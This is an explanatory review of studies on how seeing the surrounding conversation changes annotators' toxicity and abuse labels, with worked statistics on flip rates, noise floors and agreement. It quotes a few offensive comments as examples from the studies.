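# How annotators judge norm violations with and without context

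## What does it mean to judge words or actions without their context?

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an online post that reads "Keep the hell out." The previous post asked, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", and the reply just answers the question. Even a careful moderator who sees only the reply will probably call it toxic.

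To train software, companies and researchers pay annotators to make very large numbers of judgements like the moderator's. The annotators read comments, descriptions of actions or replies from AI systems, and record whether each one is toxic, immoral or unsafe. The comment, action or reply they judge is the *target*, and *context* is any information beyond the target that bears on its meaning or acceptability. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on labelling practice, points out that annotators often get very little context. An annotator who sees only the target gives a *label without context*, and one who also sees some stated piece of context gives a *label with context*.

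### How several judgements become one label

An annotator reads an item and picks one of a few options (Xenos and colleagues offered non-toxic, unsure, toxic and very toxic). Because annotators make mistakes and disagree, a project normally collects several judgements per item and combines them. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, compare two ways of doing this in well-known datasets. If four out of five annotators find a comment offensive, a majority vote labels it "offensive", while a dataset that keeps proportions records 0.8. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, averaged three judgements and rounded to the nearest of two labels, which for yes-or-no answers is the same as a majority vote.

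The way annotators' judgments are combined affects how large the influence of context appears. A *label flip* is a change in an item's final label between two conditions, for instance from toxic to not toxic. A two-to-one label flips if one annotator in the majority changes their mind, but a unanimous panel of five keeps its majority label even if two annotators change theirs. Counting flips can therefore give quite a different impression of the same data than comparing the proportions of annotators who chose each label.

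### Toxicity and norm violation

The usual definition of toxicity goes back to work on Wikipedia comments and to Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that built the widely used toxicity scorer Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Annotators who see only the comment have to guess how it would affect the people in a discussion they have not read.

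Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label for either reason. They also doubt the link between toxicity and leaving, because toxic posts repel some readers and engage others. In one experiment they cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

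Toxicity is one kind of *norm violation*. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations". On this account, an act breaks a norm only relative to a person and a setting. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 155,000 situational norms, gives the example of drinking coffee in a café, which is expected of a customer but out of place for a barista on shift. One can't always judge an act by considering each detail separately. Ziems and colleagues observe that it is typically fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not fine for a waiter to drink soda while working.

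A *descriptive label* records whether a feature is present, such as whether an outfit matches a certain description. A *normative label* records whether a rule has been broken, such as whether the outfit violates a dress code that uses the same description. Toxicity labels mix the two. "Contains a swear word" is descriptive, "should not be here" is normative, and "rude" is partly both.

### The kinds of context

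The most studied kind of context is the earlier messages in a conversation, mainly because they are easy to store and show. Annotators often see only one previous post. Next come the speaker, the audience and the relationship between them. Hester and Gray, in *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, compare "someone takes off their clothes in a public park" with the same sentence about a two-year-old. Most readers will judge the two differently, even though the act is the same.

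Another kind of context is the purpose and frame of the words. Xenos and colleagues mention an actor in a play about a murder, whose lines might be illegal elsewhere but whose audience has bought tickets to the play. A sentence can also be a quotation, a joke or a report of what someone else said. The rule in force is also context. A comedy club, a hospital ward and a children's forum have different standards, and an annotator who doesn't know which standard applies has to pick one. Finally, the circumstances of the person affected can decide whether something is harmful. Advice on skipping meals may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for a reader recovering from an eating disorder. This last kind of context hardly comes up in work on toxic comments, but it is important for replies from AI systems, where a particular person will act on the advice.

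These kinds of context overlap. A previous message can reveal that two speakers are friends, or that they are writing a story together, so an experiment that adds the previous message may add several kinds of information at once.

### What an annotator does when the context is missing

When readers label a text without context, they seem to assume a situation, usually the typical one, and judge the text in that situation rather than on its own.

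Philosophers of language have studied this habit as default interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* reports Kent Bach's view that hearers "jump to conclusions" by taking the first available reading and keeping it until something challenges it. For example, people who hear that Tom finished a paper and went skating assume he did so in that order, though the sentence doesn't specify one. The entry adds that slurs are arguably offensive by default, with an exception for banter among friends. An annotator who sees a slur in an isolated line will therefore tend to judge it offensive, even if it was banter.

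Hester and Gray make a similar case about moral psychology, where experiments often describe acts without saying who performs them. Of 52 standard dilemmas they examined, 6% gave the gender of everyone involved and none gave everyone's race. They argue that participants, at least American ones, imagine a white man when these details are missing. They mostly infer this from other research on how people imagine strangers. Their direct evidence is about age. In unpublished data, people who imagined "a man" or "a woman" mostly pictured someone in early or middle adulthood, so people who read the park sentence without context are likely to imagine an adult.

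*Interpretation modeling*, a 2023 paper whose annotators wrote out what isolated sentences implied, describes them as using their own mental picture of people to fill in what was missing. Arhin and colleagues found the fragment "why Arabs lose wars" in a dataset of labelled posts. They could not tell what it came from, since it might be the title of a history book or the start of a rant, but the original annotators had labelled it anyway.

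Annotators who see a text without context imagine a situation for it, so an experiment on context compares an imagined situation with a stated one. If the stated context is close to what annotators would have imagined, it will not change their labels. Most comments come from fairly ordinary situations, which is one reason to expect most labels to stay the same when annotators learn more, and most do. The labels that do change should mostly be those where the real situation is unusual.

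### Agreement and validity

*Annotator agreement* is how far annotators give the same item the same label. Raw percentages flatter, since people who guess will sometimes match, and so researchers correct for chance. The family of measures called kappa does it like this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of annotators in the study by Xenos and colleagues agreed 92% of the time. The study's version of kappa treats both labels as equally likely, which puts chance agreement at 50% and gives a score of (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. This high score can mislead because nearly all the comments were harmless. Two people who each labelled 4% of them "toxic" at random would also agree about 92% of the time. That pair would score roughly zero on measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which estimate chance agreement from how often annotators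 actually use each label. Readers therefore need to know how an agreement score corrects for chance before they can interpret it.

Annotators can really agree on a label that lacks *construct validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is named after. Suppose ten annotators see "Keep the hell out" on its own and all call it toxic. They agree because they share a default assumption, but all ten are wrong about what the writer did. Annotators can also reasonably disagree because they bring different assumptions to the same item, a possibility that *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) raises for judgements about what one sentence implies about another. Low agreement may then come from missing information rather than carelessness.

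The problem also affects toxicity classifiers. Researchers usually test them against human labels, but Hartmann and colleagues object that a good match may show only that the classifier has learned the annotation scheme. If the annotators mistook surface rudeness for toxicity, a classifier that makes the same mistake will score well.

### The annotator is a separate variable

Labels also depend on who assigns them. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+, and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

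An item's context includes the speaker's identity but not the annotator's. Telling an annotator that a Black man wrote a post adds to the context, while replacing the annotator changes who judges the post. An annotator's background still affects what situation they imagine when none is stated and how they interpret one that is. For example, two annotators for Ziems and colleagues judged whether it is normal for Cambodians to honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year. Both had this context, but one marked the custom as normal and the other, who was probably unfamiliar with it, marked it as unexpected.

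### Two ways to run the comparison

An experimenter can give the two conditions to different annotators or to the same ones. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used different annotators for 250 Wikipedia comments. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Nobody could be in both groups, because someone who had already read the context could not judge the comment as if they hadn't. With this design, the annotators differ between conditions, as well as the information they see. Random assignment evens out the groups on average, but two small groups can still differ.

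Suppose 30% of all available annotators would call a certain comment toxic, with or without context. A random panel of three would return a toxic majority about 22% of the time, so two such panels would give the comment opposite labels about one time in three (2 × 0.216 × 0.784 ≈ 0.34). For a comment that only 2% of annotators would call toxic, the figure is about one in four hundred. The *noise floor* is the share of labels in a whole dataset that would flip between two independent panels even if context had no effect, and borderline comments raise it sharply. Flips are evidence that context affects labels only to the extent that their share exceeds this floor.

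Having the same annotators judge texts both with and without context removes the differences between panels, though people are not perfectly consistent with themselves either. Arhin and colleagues, for example, had their own team label each text under three assumptions: that certain words determine the label, that some innocent use is possible, and that the speaker belongs to the group the text mentions. The weakness of such a design is that participants can see what is being varied. Someone who has just called a comment toxic and then receives one extra fact about it may suspect that the fact is supposed to change their answer, or may keep the first answer to be consistent. Separating the two sessions by some weeks helps with both problems.

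In either design, annotators may not read the context they are shown. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues included more of the preceding conversation, workers tended to ignore it altogether. The researchers went back to showing a single previous comment and asked an extra question about it to make sure workers had read it.

### Where the labels go

Labels made on text fragments can have effects well beyond the original annotation task. Perspective scores short texts without the surrounding conversation. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate the models. A mistaken default assumption about missing context can therefore affect both which text a model is trained on and how well its behavior is rated.

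AI developers also collect judgements about their systems' replies, typically by asking a rater which of two answers to a message is better. These judgements, whether from people or from other models, are *reward data*. Developers use them to train a *reward model*, which scores new replies, and then train the AI system towards replies with high scores. If raters saw only the last message of a long conversation, or knew nothing about the user, their preferences fit whatever user they imagined. The reward model lacks the information that would show a preference held only for that user, so it will apply the preference to everyone whose messages look similar. *Hidden context* is context that affects which reply is better but is missing from what the reward model is given. A mistake caused by hidden context can spread further than a mislabelled comment in a moderation queue, because the reward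 model can repeat it across millions of conversations.

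## How often does the preceding conversation change a toxicity label?

The preceding conversation usually doesn't change a toxicity label. Three experiments have compared labels given with and without the earlier messages, one using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, one using comments from news sites, and one using tweets. About 5% of labels changed in both the Wikipedia and news experiments, and about 13% changed in the tweet experiment. Annotators who saw the context called more of the Wikipedia comments toxic, but fewer of the news comments and tweets.

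### What the experiments found

In the Wikipedia experiment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two separate groups judge the same 250 comments, with three judgements per comment in each group. Without context, 11 comments were labelled toxic. With the previous comment and the discussion title, 16 were. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%): nine were toxic only with context, and four only without it. The totals differ by only five because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

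Context can change a toxicity label in either direction. One reply consisted of the phrases "Pigs Are People Too" and "Avant-garde a clue", which mean little without the previous comment, which asked what would follow if a user were a lesbian. Annotators called the reply toxic only when they saw that context. Another reply, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", sounds hateful on its own. Its author was answering an editor who had just realised that people might misread a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, and annotators who knew this did not call the reply toxic.

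Xenos and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with a random sample of 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. The archive already had toxicity labels from annotators who had seen each comment alone. Xenos and colleagues recruited five new annotators per comment and showed them the previous comment as well. They then calculated how sensitive each comment was to its context:

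sensitivity = share of annotators calling it toxic without context − share calling it toxic with context

A comment has positive sensitivity if annotators are more likely to call it toxic when they see it alone. One reply asked whether the other person was "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Of the annotators who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic. None did after reading the previous comment, whose author complained that "they" had destroyed the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same here, so the reply has a sensitivity of +70 percentage points. Context had the opposite effect on "Oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale". About 37% of annotators called it toxic alone, and 80% did when they saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", perhaps because the two lines together read as a quarrel.

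Toxicity scores were the same with and without context for 66.1% of the comments. Another 24.3% seemed less toxic with context, and 9.6% seemed more toxic. When the researchers reduced each set of judgements to a yes-or-no label, only 5.3% of the labels changed, because most shifts in score were too small to change the label. Very few scores shifted by 70 points or more.

The experiment on Twitter found a much larger effect. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers relabel 8,018 tweets from an existing dataset of about 100,000 in two rounds. In the first round, workers read the earlier tweets in the thread before judging whether a tweet was abusive. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets alone. Each tweet's label in each round was the majority of three judgements. The workers labelled 1,472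 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), a reanalysis of these data, reports that 1,070 labels (13% of the tweets) changed, 81% of them from abusive to not abusive. Combined with the totals, this implies that about 871 tweets lost the abusive label when annotators saw the thread and about 199 gained it.

### Did the annotators change too?

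An experiment on context should change what annotators see and nothing else. All three fall short of this, to different degrees.

Only 19 people judged the Wikipedia comments with context and 23 judged them without, so each person supplied between 30 and 40 of their group's 750 judgements, and one or two unusually strict people could shift the result. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rise in toxicity is statistically significant (p < 0.01), presumably from a test on finer data than the final labels, because the final labels alone can't support it. If flips in either direction were equally likely, 13 flips would split at least as unevenly as nine to four about 27% of the time. Some of the 13 flips would also have happened if both groups had seen the same thing. The group with context was also asked whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the target, which may have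 made those annotators more alert to toxicity.

They also ran a larger comparison, which gives better evidence of whether context leads to more or fewer toxic labels. Workers labelled 10,000 Wikipedia comments without context and 10,000 different ones with it. The workers marked 59 comments as toxic in the first set (0.6%) and 151 in the second (1.5%), a difference too large to be due to chance. Because the sets contain different comments, it's impossible to count how many labels context changed, but random samples this large should be about equally toxic.

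Annotators without context called 4.4% of comments toxic in the small experiment but 0.6% in the large one, although both used random comments from the same kind of page. At the lower rate, the small sample should have contained one or two toxic comments instead of 11. Something other than context, most likely the choice of workers, caused this roughly sevenfold difference. The two halves of the large experiment also used different groups of workers (286 people without context and 196 with it, possibly overlapping), so context may not explain all of the increase from 0.6% to 1.5%.

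The news experiment provides the weakest evidence on this point because it compared new labels with old ones. If the five new annotators were more tolerant than the original ones, the difference would look like an effect of context. The panels also differed in size. Xenos and colleagues describe the original panels as having ten annotators each, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, rebuilt 1.25 million comments from the archive's conversations and found that 66% of the comments had exactly four annotators.

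Differences in panel size can change a comment's score even when context has no effect. Four annotators can produce toxic shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and five can produce 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The two scores can match only if both panels are unanimous, so one dissenting vote in either makes a comment count as changed. If every annotator had a 5% chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without context, a panel of four and a panel of five would still give different scores about 37% of the time. Xenos and colleagues found different scores for 33.9% of comments, so that figure is very little evidence that context matters. Where the original panel did have ten members, it was also more likely to include someone who called a harmless comment toxic, which makes comments look more toxic without context.

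Xenos and colleagues also tried a stricter count on a separate random sample of 250 comments. They counted a comment as sensitive only if its two scores differed by more than the sum of their standard errors, and 43 comments (17.2%) met this threshold. With panels this small, chance differences will often meet it too.

None of this explains why 2,408 comments became less toxic and only 960 more toxic. The imbalance needs a systematic cause, and Yue and Vance's reanalysis suggests that context is only part of it. Among 9,903 of the comments, the original annotators called 7.2% toxic, while the annotators who saw the previous comment called 1.2% toxic. (Yue and Vance count a tied vote as toxic, which may be why this net fall of six points is larger than the 5.3% of flips that Xenos and colleagues report.) At least five in six of the toxic labels disappeared. One extra comment seems unlikely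 to have removed that many, since reading the available thread removed the label from only about 59% of the abusive tweets in the Twitter experiment. The new annotators probably also applied a stricter standard for calling a comment toxic.

Yue and Vance also found that replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as other replies with the original labels, and 3.36 times as likely with the new ones. Perhaps annotators who could see a hostile exchange judged the reply as part of it, but a stricter standard for "toxic" could produce a similar rise without context. In the wider archive, the same ratio rises from 1.96 to 3.72 when Yue and Vance raise the share of annotators who must call a comment toxic from 30% to 80%. To separate the two explanations, the new annotators would have had to label some of the comments without context.

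Menini and colleagues did this, collecting new labels in both conditions with the same instructions and the same pool of workers, although their dataset already had labels from an earlier project. The earlier project had labelled 24% of these tweets abusive or hateful, while the new workers labelled 18% abusive when they also saw no context. If Menini and colleagues had compared the old labels with their new labels made with context, as Xenos and colleagues did, they would have reported a fall from 24% to 10% and overstated the effect by about two thirds.

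Their design still has a weakness, because all the labels with context were collected first. If the workers became harsher over the three months, or if the people available from the pool changed, the labels without context would look harsher for that reason. Reversing the order for half the tweets would have dealt with this. Memory is less of a worry, because anyone who remembered a thread would have judged the tweet more as they had the first time, which would shrink the difference.

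### Longer threads and missing tweets

Menini and colleagues report that annotators call fewer tweets abusive as the context gets longer. Readers can check this against the paper's counts, which are divided by thread length in both rounds.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Number of tweets | Abusive without context | Abusive with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% |
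| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% |

The last column falls as threads get longer, but so does the column before it, which comes from workers who hadn't seen the threads and couldn't know their length. Tweets from long threads evidently look milder even without the thread, perhaps because people who keep talking for seven or more tweets tend to get along.

The effect of context is the gap between the two columns, which is about eight percentage points at every length. The relative effect does grow with thread length, which partly supports the claim. Context removed 42% of the abusive labels in the shortest threads, 47% in the middle group and 56% in the longest. Longer threads may be better at showing that an abusive-looking tweet isn't abusive, or the abusive-looking tweets in long threads may be of a kind that any context would more easily show to be non-abusive. To find out, researchers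 would have to show different annotators one, three or ten earlier messages from the same thread. They would also have to make sure the annotators read them, because the Wikipedia workers readily ignored longer contexts.

A harder problem is that many tweets were no longer available. When Menini and colleagues collected the threads from Twitter in August and September 2019, they could retrieve only 38% of the tweets that the earlier project had labelled abusive or hateful, compared with 55% of the others. Some users had probably deleted their tweets, and Twitter had suspended some accounts.

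The abusive tweets that were still available are unlikely to be typical. People complain about threats and racist insults but usually not about friends swearing at each other, so the remaining tweets probably include too many that only look abusive and that annotators would judge harmless in context. Earlier messages in the threads were also missing, and if the hostile ones disappeared more often, the remaining conversation would look friendlier than it was. Both losses would exaggerate how lenient context makes annotators, but by an unknown amount.

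The 13% flip rate also applies only to tweets whose preceding conversation was available. Menini and colleagues retrieved 49,448 tweets and could still find an earlier tweet in the conversation for about one in six. Annotators could not have seen any context for the rest, so earlier messages could change much less than 13% of the labels in the full dataset.

### Why the direction differs

Menini and colleagues called the Wikipedia result surprising and pointed to the different site, the shorter context and the small sample. Other papers have misreported earlier findings. Xenos and colleagues describe their own finding as consistent with the Wikipedia experiment, saying that annotators in that experiment found fewer posts toxic when they saw the previous post, when in fact they found more. Four people worked on both papers. The Xenos paper later says correctly that context can raise or lower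 perceived toxicity. Ljubešić and colleagues, in a later annotation experiment, misstate the direction that Xenos and colleagues found. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* reverses the order of the two Twitter rounds. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a more recent paper on detecting abuse, reports the Wikipedia direction correctly and contrasts it with the Twitter result.

The contrast makes sense because swearing suggests anger, so a profane tweet looks hostile to annotators until they see a thread that shows otherwise. In one thread, a user jokes about phoning someone who is "fucking ignoring" an email, and a second user plays along as the other party: "I'm fucking hanging up now." Alone, the second tweet looks like someone aggressively ending a call. Sarcasm can also look hostile without context. "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" was a jab at a university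 trustee who had said he was running out of sympathy for abuse victims.

Menini and colleagues measured how strongly the abusive label depended on swearing. They checked each tweet against a list of profanities and calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no features. It was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Some of the drop occurred because annotators labeled fewer tweets abusive when they had context. If 18% of the tweets contained a profanity, for example, the coefficient with context could not have exceeded about 0.70, even if every abusive tweet had contained one. That would still leave a large drop, from 0.70 to 0.39. Annotators relied much less on swear words when they could see the thread.

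An insinuating reply, by contrast, looks harmless until the annotator reads the previous message, because its wording is polite. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "Great argument!", a reply to a comment that called someone's arguments "nail perfect" and then told another person "you're inherently stupid". They also imagine someone asking "might it be that I am sincere?" and getting the answer "nope, I don't think so". Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about articles under a civility policy, may well have more of this veiled rudeness and less friendly swearing than Twitter does.

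The direction of the change depends on the kind of language, but it also depends on how many messages look toxic without context. Among messages that looked harmless alone, similar shares changed label with context: nine of 239 Wikipedia comments (3.8%) became toxic, and about 199 of 6,546 tweets (3.0%) became abusive. Context also cleared four of the 11 Wikipedia comments that had looked toxic alone (36%) and about 871 of the 1,472 tweets that had looked abusive (59%). But only 4% of the Wikipedia comments had looked toxic alone, against 18% of tweets that had looked abusive, so Wikipedia had very few comments that context could clear.

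If the Wikipedia rates had applied to a sample in which 18% of comments looked toxic, about 3% of all comments would have gained the toxic label and nearly 7% would have lost it. The Wikipedia experiment would then have found that context makes annotators more lenient. Four out of 11 is a very rough basis for a rate, and the rates might change in a different sample. Still, the two experiments' findings about how context affects a given message may differ less than their headline results suggest. The larger Wikipedia comparison also fits this account, because annotators called only 0.6% of its comments toxic without context, which left the toxic share little room to fall.

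Only about 7% of the news comments were judged toxic without context, so at the Wikipedia rates, adding context would have raised that share slightly, but it fell to about 1%. This is another reason to suspect that the change of annotators caused much of the drop, and to give the experiment little weight on whether context raises or lowers toxicity. Its estimate that 94.7% of labels stayed the same is more useful. Context and the new annotators together changed only about one label in twenty, so context alone probably changed fewer, unless the two had opposite effects.

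### A newer test with invented conversations

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) chose the mix of harmless-looking and toxic-looking messages in *ModelCitizens*, which most datasets leave to chance. They took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people, and had the language model GPT-4o write one harmful and one benign context for each. Each context had a comment before the statement and a comment after it. After discarding poor ones, they had 4,302 pairs of statement and context. Annotators rated the statements first alone and then in context, on a scale from 1 to 5, and anything above 3 counted as toxic. Each item got six ratings, half of them from members of the group it was about.

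Overall, annotators labeled 40% of the items toxic both with and without context. But context changed individual labels in both directions, which comparing only the totals would miss. It mostly turned benign labels into toxic ones for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and mostly did the reverse for the other five groups.

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that context can reveal toxicity that annotators had overlooked for some groups and reduce oversensitivity about others. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because GPT-4o may have written more damning contexts for some groups than for others, and discarding the poor ones may have left an uneven mix. It also can't show how often context matters in ordinary conversations, because half of its contexts were harmful by design. It does show that the same set of statements can become more or less toxic depending on the conversation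 around them, so there is little reason to expect context to always shift toxicity in the same direction.

### How many of the flips needed the context?

A flipped label doesn't prove that the earlier messages changed anyone's judgment of a tweet. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* reports that one author reviewed the 1,070 flipped tweets and judged that an annotator needed the context in 55% of cases. In another 14%, the label was arbitrary, so three different workers might have flipped it anyway.

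By this count, about 590 of the 8,018 tweets, or 7%, needed their context, which is roughly half the raw flip rate. The count relies on one person's reading, with no second coder for comparison. That person might also have found tweets that needed context among the thousands whose labels didn't flip, for instance where annotators had guessed the situation correctly without seeing it.

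## Are labels given with context better, or only different?

In the Wikipedia experiment, 5.2% of 250 labels flipped between a panel that saw the context and one that didn't. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used only one panel in each condition, so they couldn't measure what share of labels would flip by chance, but made-up numbers can give an idea of its size.

### How many labels would flip anyway?

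Suppose that context has no effect. In 50 of the 250 comments, each annotator has a 20% chance of saying "toxic", and in the other 200 the chance is only 1%. A panel of three calls a comment toxic if at least two members do. If each member says "toxic" with probability p, the panel does so with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.2, q is 0.104. Two independent panels give opposite labels with probability 2q(1 − q) = 0.186, so they disagree on about 9.3 of the 50 borderline comments. The 200 mild comments add only about 0.1. The total is about 9.4 of the 250 comments, which makes the noise floor 3.8%.

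The Wikipedia experiment's 13 flips are only slightly above this floor. Under these assumptions, chance alone would produce 13 or more flips about 14% of the time.

The floor depends on what we assume about the comments. The panel without context labeled 11 comments toxic. If any panel would label those 11 toxic and the rest harmless, the floor would be zero. If every comment had the same 4.4% chance of a toxic label, two panels would disagree on about 21 comments (8.4%). Neither extreme is believable, but the observed flip rate of 5.2% falls between them, so we can't conclude from that rate alone that context changed anything.

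Larger panels would disagree with each other less often. In the made-up example, two panels of five would disagree on 2.2% of the comments and two panels of nine on 0.8%, because a 20% minority rarely wins a vote among nine people. But if a comment divides annotators evenly, two panels will disagree about it half the time, however large they are.

Two panels in each condition would be better still, because researchers could then measure the floor, which is the rate at which panels in the same condition disagree. If a panel without context calls a comment toxic with probability a, and a panel with context does so with probability b, then panels in different conditions disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Panels in the same condition disagree with probability a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), averaged over the two conditions. Subtracting this floor leaves (a − b)², which is the disagreement due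 to context. Because the difference is squared, even a large effect of context can leave the flip rate just above the floor. For example, if context raises the chance of a toxic label from 10% to 40%, the two conditions disagree only nine percentage points more often than the floor.

### The best-controlled experiment

*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) used the same ten annotators for labelling with and without context. The annotators were master's students in Ljubljana, each of whom had already labelled about 20,000 English comments. They labelled each of 10,759 comments and replies from 100 discussion threads under YouTube videos about COVID-19 as acceptable, inappropriate (obscene or vulgar), offensive, or violent (inciting physical violence).

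In the first round, annotators read whole threads. Two weeks later, they judged single comments in random order. Each comment got two judgements per round, from four different people in all. Because the same group of annotators worked in both rounds, neither round had a stricter group. The news experiment compared new annotators with old ones, so it couldn't rule out a difference in strictness between the groups.

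The researchers used agreement as their measure of quality. They calculated it with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that treats the four classes as ordered, so a split between "acceptable" and "violent" counts as a bigger disagreement than one between "acceptable" and "inappropriate". They calculated alpha for each annotator against the others. The median was 0.617 with context and 0.582 without, and eight of the ten annotators agreed more with the others when they had context. Replies gained more (from 0.548 to 0.600) than top-level comments (from 0.607 to 0.617), which makes sense because a reply depends more on what came before it.

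The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the test treats the ten alphas as separate measurements, even though a disagreement between two annotators lowers both their scores. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Ljubešić and colleagues conclude that context matters more for replies because the gain is significant for replies and not quite significant for top-level comments (p = 0.084). They would have needed to test the difference between the two gains to establish this.

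Agreement might also have risen because of the order in which annotators read the comments. The annotators with context worked through one thread at a time, while those without it saw comments from many threads in random order. Two annotators who read the same fifty angry comments in a row may both get into the habit of calling the next one offensive, and so agree more often without understanding any single comment better. Researchers could check this by showing every comment with its thread but switching to a different thread each time.

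The annotators called 71.6% of comments acceptable with context and 74.1% without. Nearly all of the difference was in the offensive class. Context made these annotators slightly harsher, whereas it had made the Twitter annotators much more lenient. In both experiments, the round with context came first, so a general tendency to become harsher or more lenient in a second round could explain one of these results but not both.

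The most striking difference concerns violent comments. For each comment, the researchers paired every judgement made with context with every judgement made without it, giving four pairs per comment and about 40,000 in total. In 62 pairs, the annotator with context labelled the comment "violent" and the one without context labelled it "acceptable". The reverse happened in 23 pairs, whereas noise alone should make the two counts about equal.

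One comment can supply four of these pairs, however, so the 62 pairs could come from as few as 16 comments and the 23 from as few as six. A split of 16 to six would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The effect is probably real, but the result rests on a small number of comments.

One of those comments was "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb". Both annotators who saw it without context called it acceptable, and may have imagined someone joking about cleaning or pest control. It appeared under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress, and both annotators who knew this called it violent.

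The annotators agreed perfectly about this comment within each round, but gave it opposite labels in the two rounds. By agreement alone, the rounds would be equally good here, although at least one pair of annotators must be wrong if the comment has a correct label. Most readers will side with the pair who knew which room the writer meant, because of what the video shows rather than the agreement score.

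Ljubešić and colleagues noticed that the largest disagreements, like this one, usually depended more on the topic of the video and the whole thread than on the messages just before the comment. An experiment that adds only the previous comment would miss many such cases.

### When context lowers agreement

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) found that context made annotators agree less. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 1,500 comments that moderators had removed from popular Reddit forums. Some workers saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post it responded to.

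The experiment had three parts with 500 comments each. One compared men with women, one compared people on the political left, centre and right, and one compared people under 30 with older people. Three people from each group judged each comment in each condition, and nobody took part in both conditions.

| Part of the experiment | Raw agreement without context | Raw agreement with context | Kappa without context | Kappa with context |
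|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 65% | 57% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Political orientation | 60% | 55% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Age | 59% | 51% | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Over the whole dataset, the share of votes for "toxic" rose from 33.5% without context to 37.9% with it. The share of comments with at least one toxic vote rose from 77% to 89%.

Madhyastha and colleagues write that the labels differed significantly between the conditions, but they report "p > 0.05", which normally means the opposite and is probably a misprint. The number of comments with a toxic majority rose by 45, from 28.1% to 31.1% of the 1,500. For a difference of that size, a paired test gives a p-value below 0.05 if fewer than about 530 labels flipped. About 630 would have flipped if the two sets of labels had been unrelated. The annotators agreed to some extent about which comments were toxic, so the real number was probably under 530.

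More seriously, the question changed along with the context. Workers who saw only the comment judged whether it was toxic, while those who also saw the title and image judged whether the sample as a whole was toxic and then marked which parts made it so. They marked the comment in 81.2% of the toxic judgements and only the title or image in 15.7%. If these shares apply to individual votes, workers with context judged the comment toxic in about 30.8% of votes (81.2% of the 37.9% that were toxic), compared with 33.5% without context. The reported increase may therefore come entirely from toxic titles and images.

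The changed question could also explain some of the fall in agreement, because workers with context had more material to judge and so more to disagree about. Most of the images contained text, such as memes and screenshots of conversations, and people can disagree about a meme as easily as about a comment.

With context, right-leaning annotators called fewer comments toxic, while left-leaning and centrist annotators called more of them toxic. The share of comments that a majority of right-leaning annotators called toxic fell from 10.2% without context to 4.8% with it. The share rose from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning annotators and from 23.4% to 31.0% among those in the centre. Perhaps the post's title and image made a removed comment look like fair political argument to people on the right and like an attack to people on the left.

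The right-leaning labels are quite noisy, though. Without context, 46.4% of the comments got at least one toxic vote from the three right-leaning annotators. If each annotator had voted "toxic" on a random 19% of the comments, about 47% would have got at least one toxic vote and about 9% a toxic majority, both close to the actual figures. The annotators seem to have used the label at similarly low rates but agreed little on which comments were toxic. Each person could judge at most 50 comments, so at least 30 people supplied each group's 1,500 votes in each condition, but there may not have been many more. The fall from 10.2% to 4.8% could therefore partly reflect which right-leaning people took part in each condition.

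### Why agreement can't settle the question

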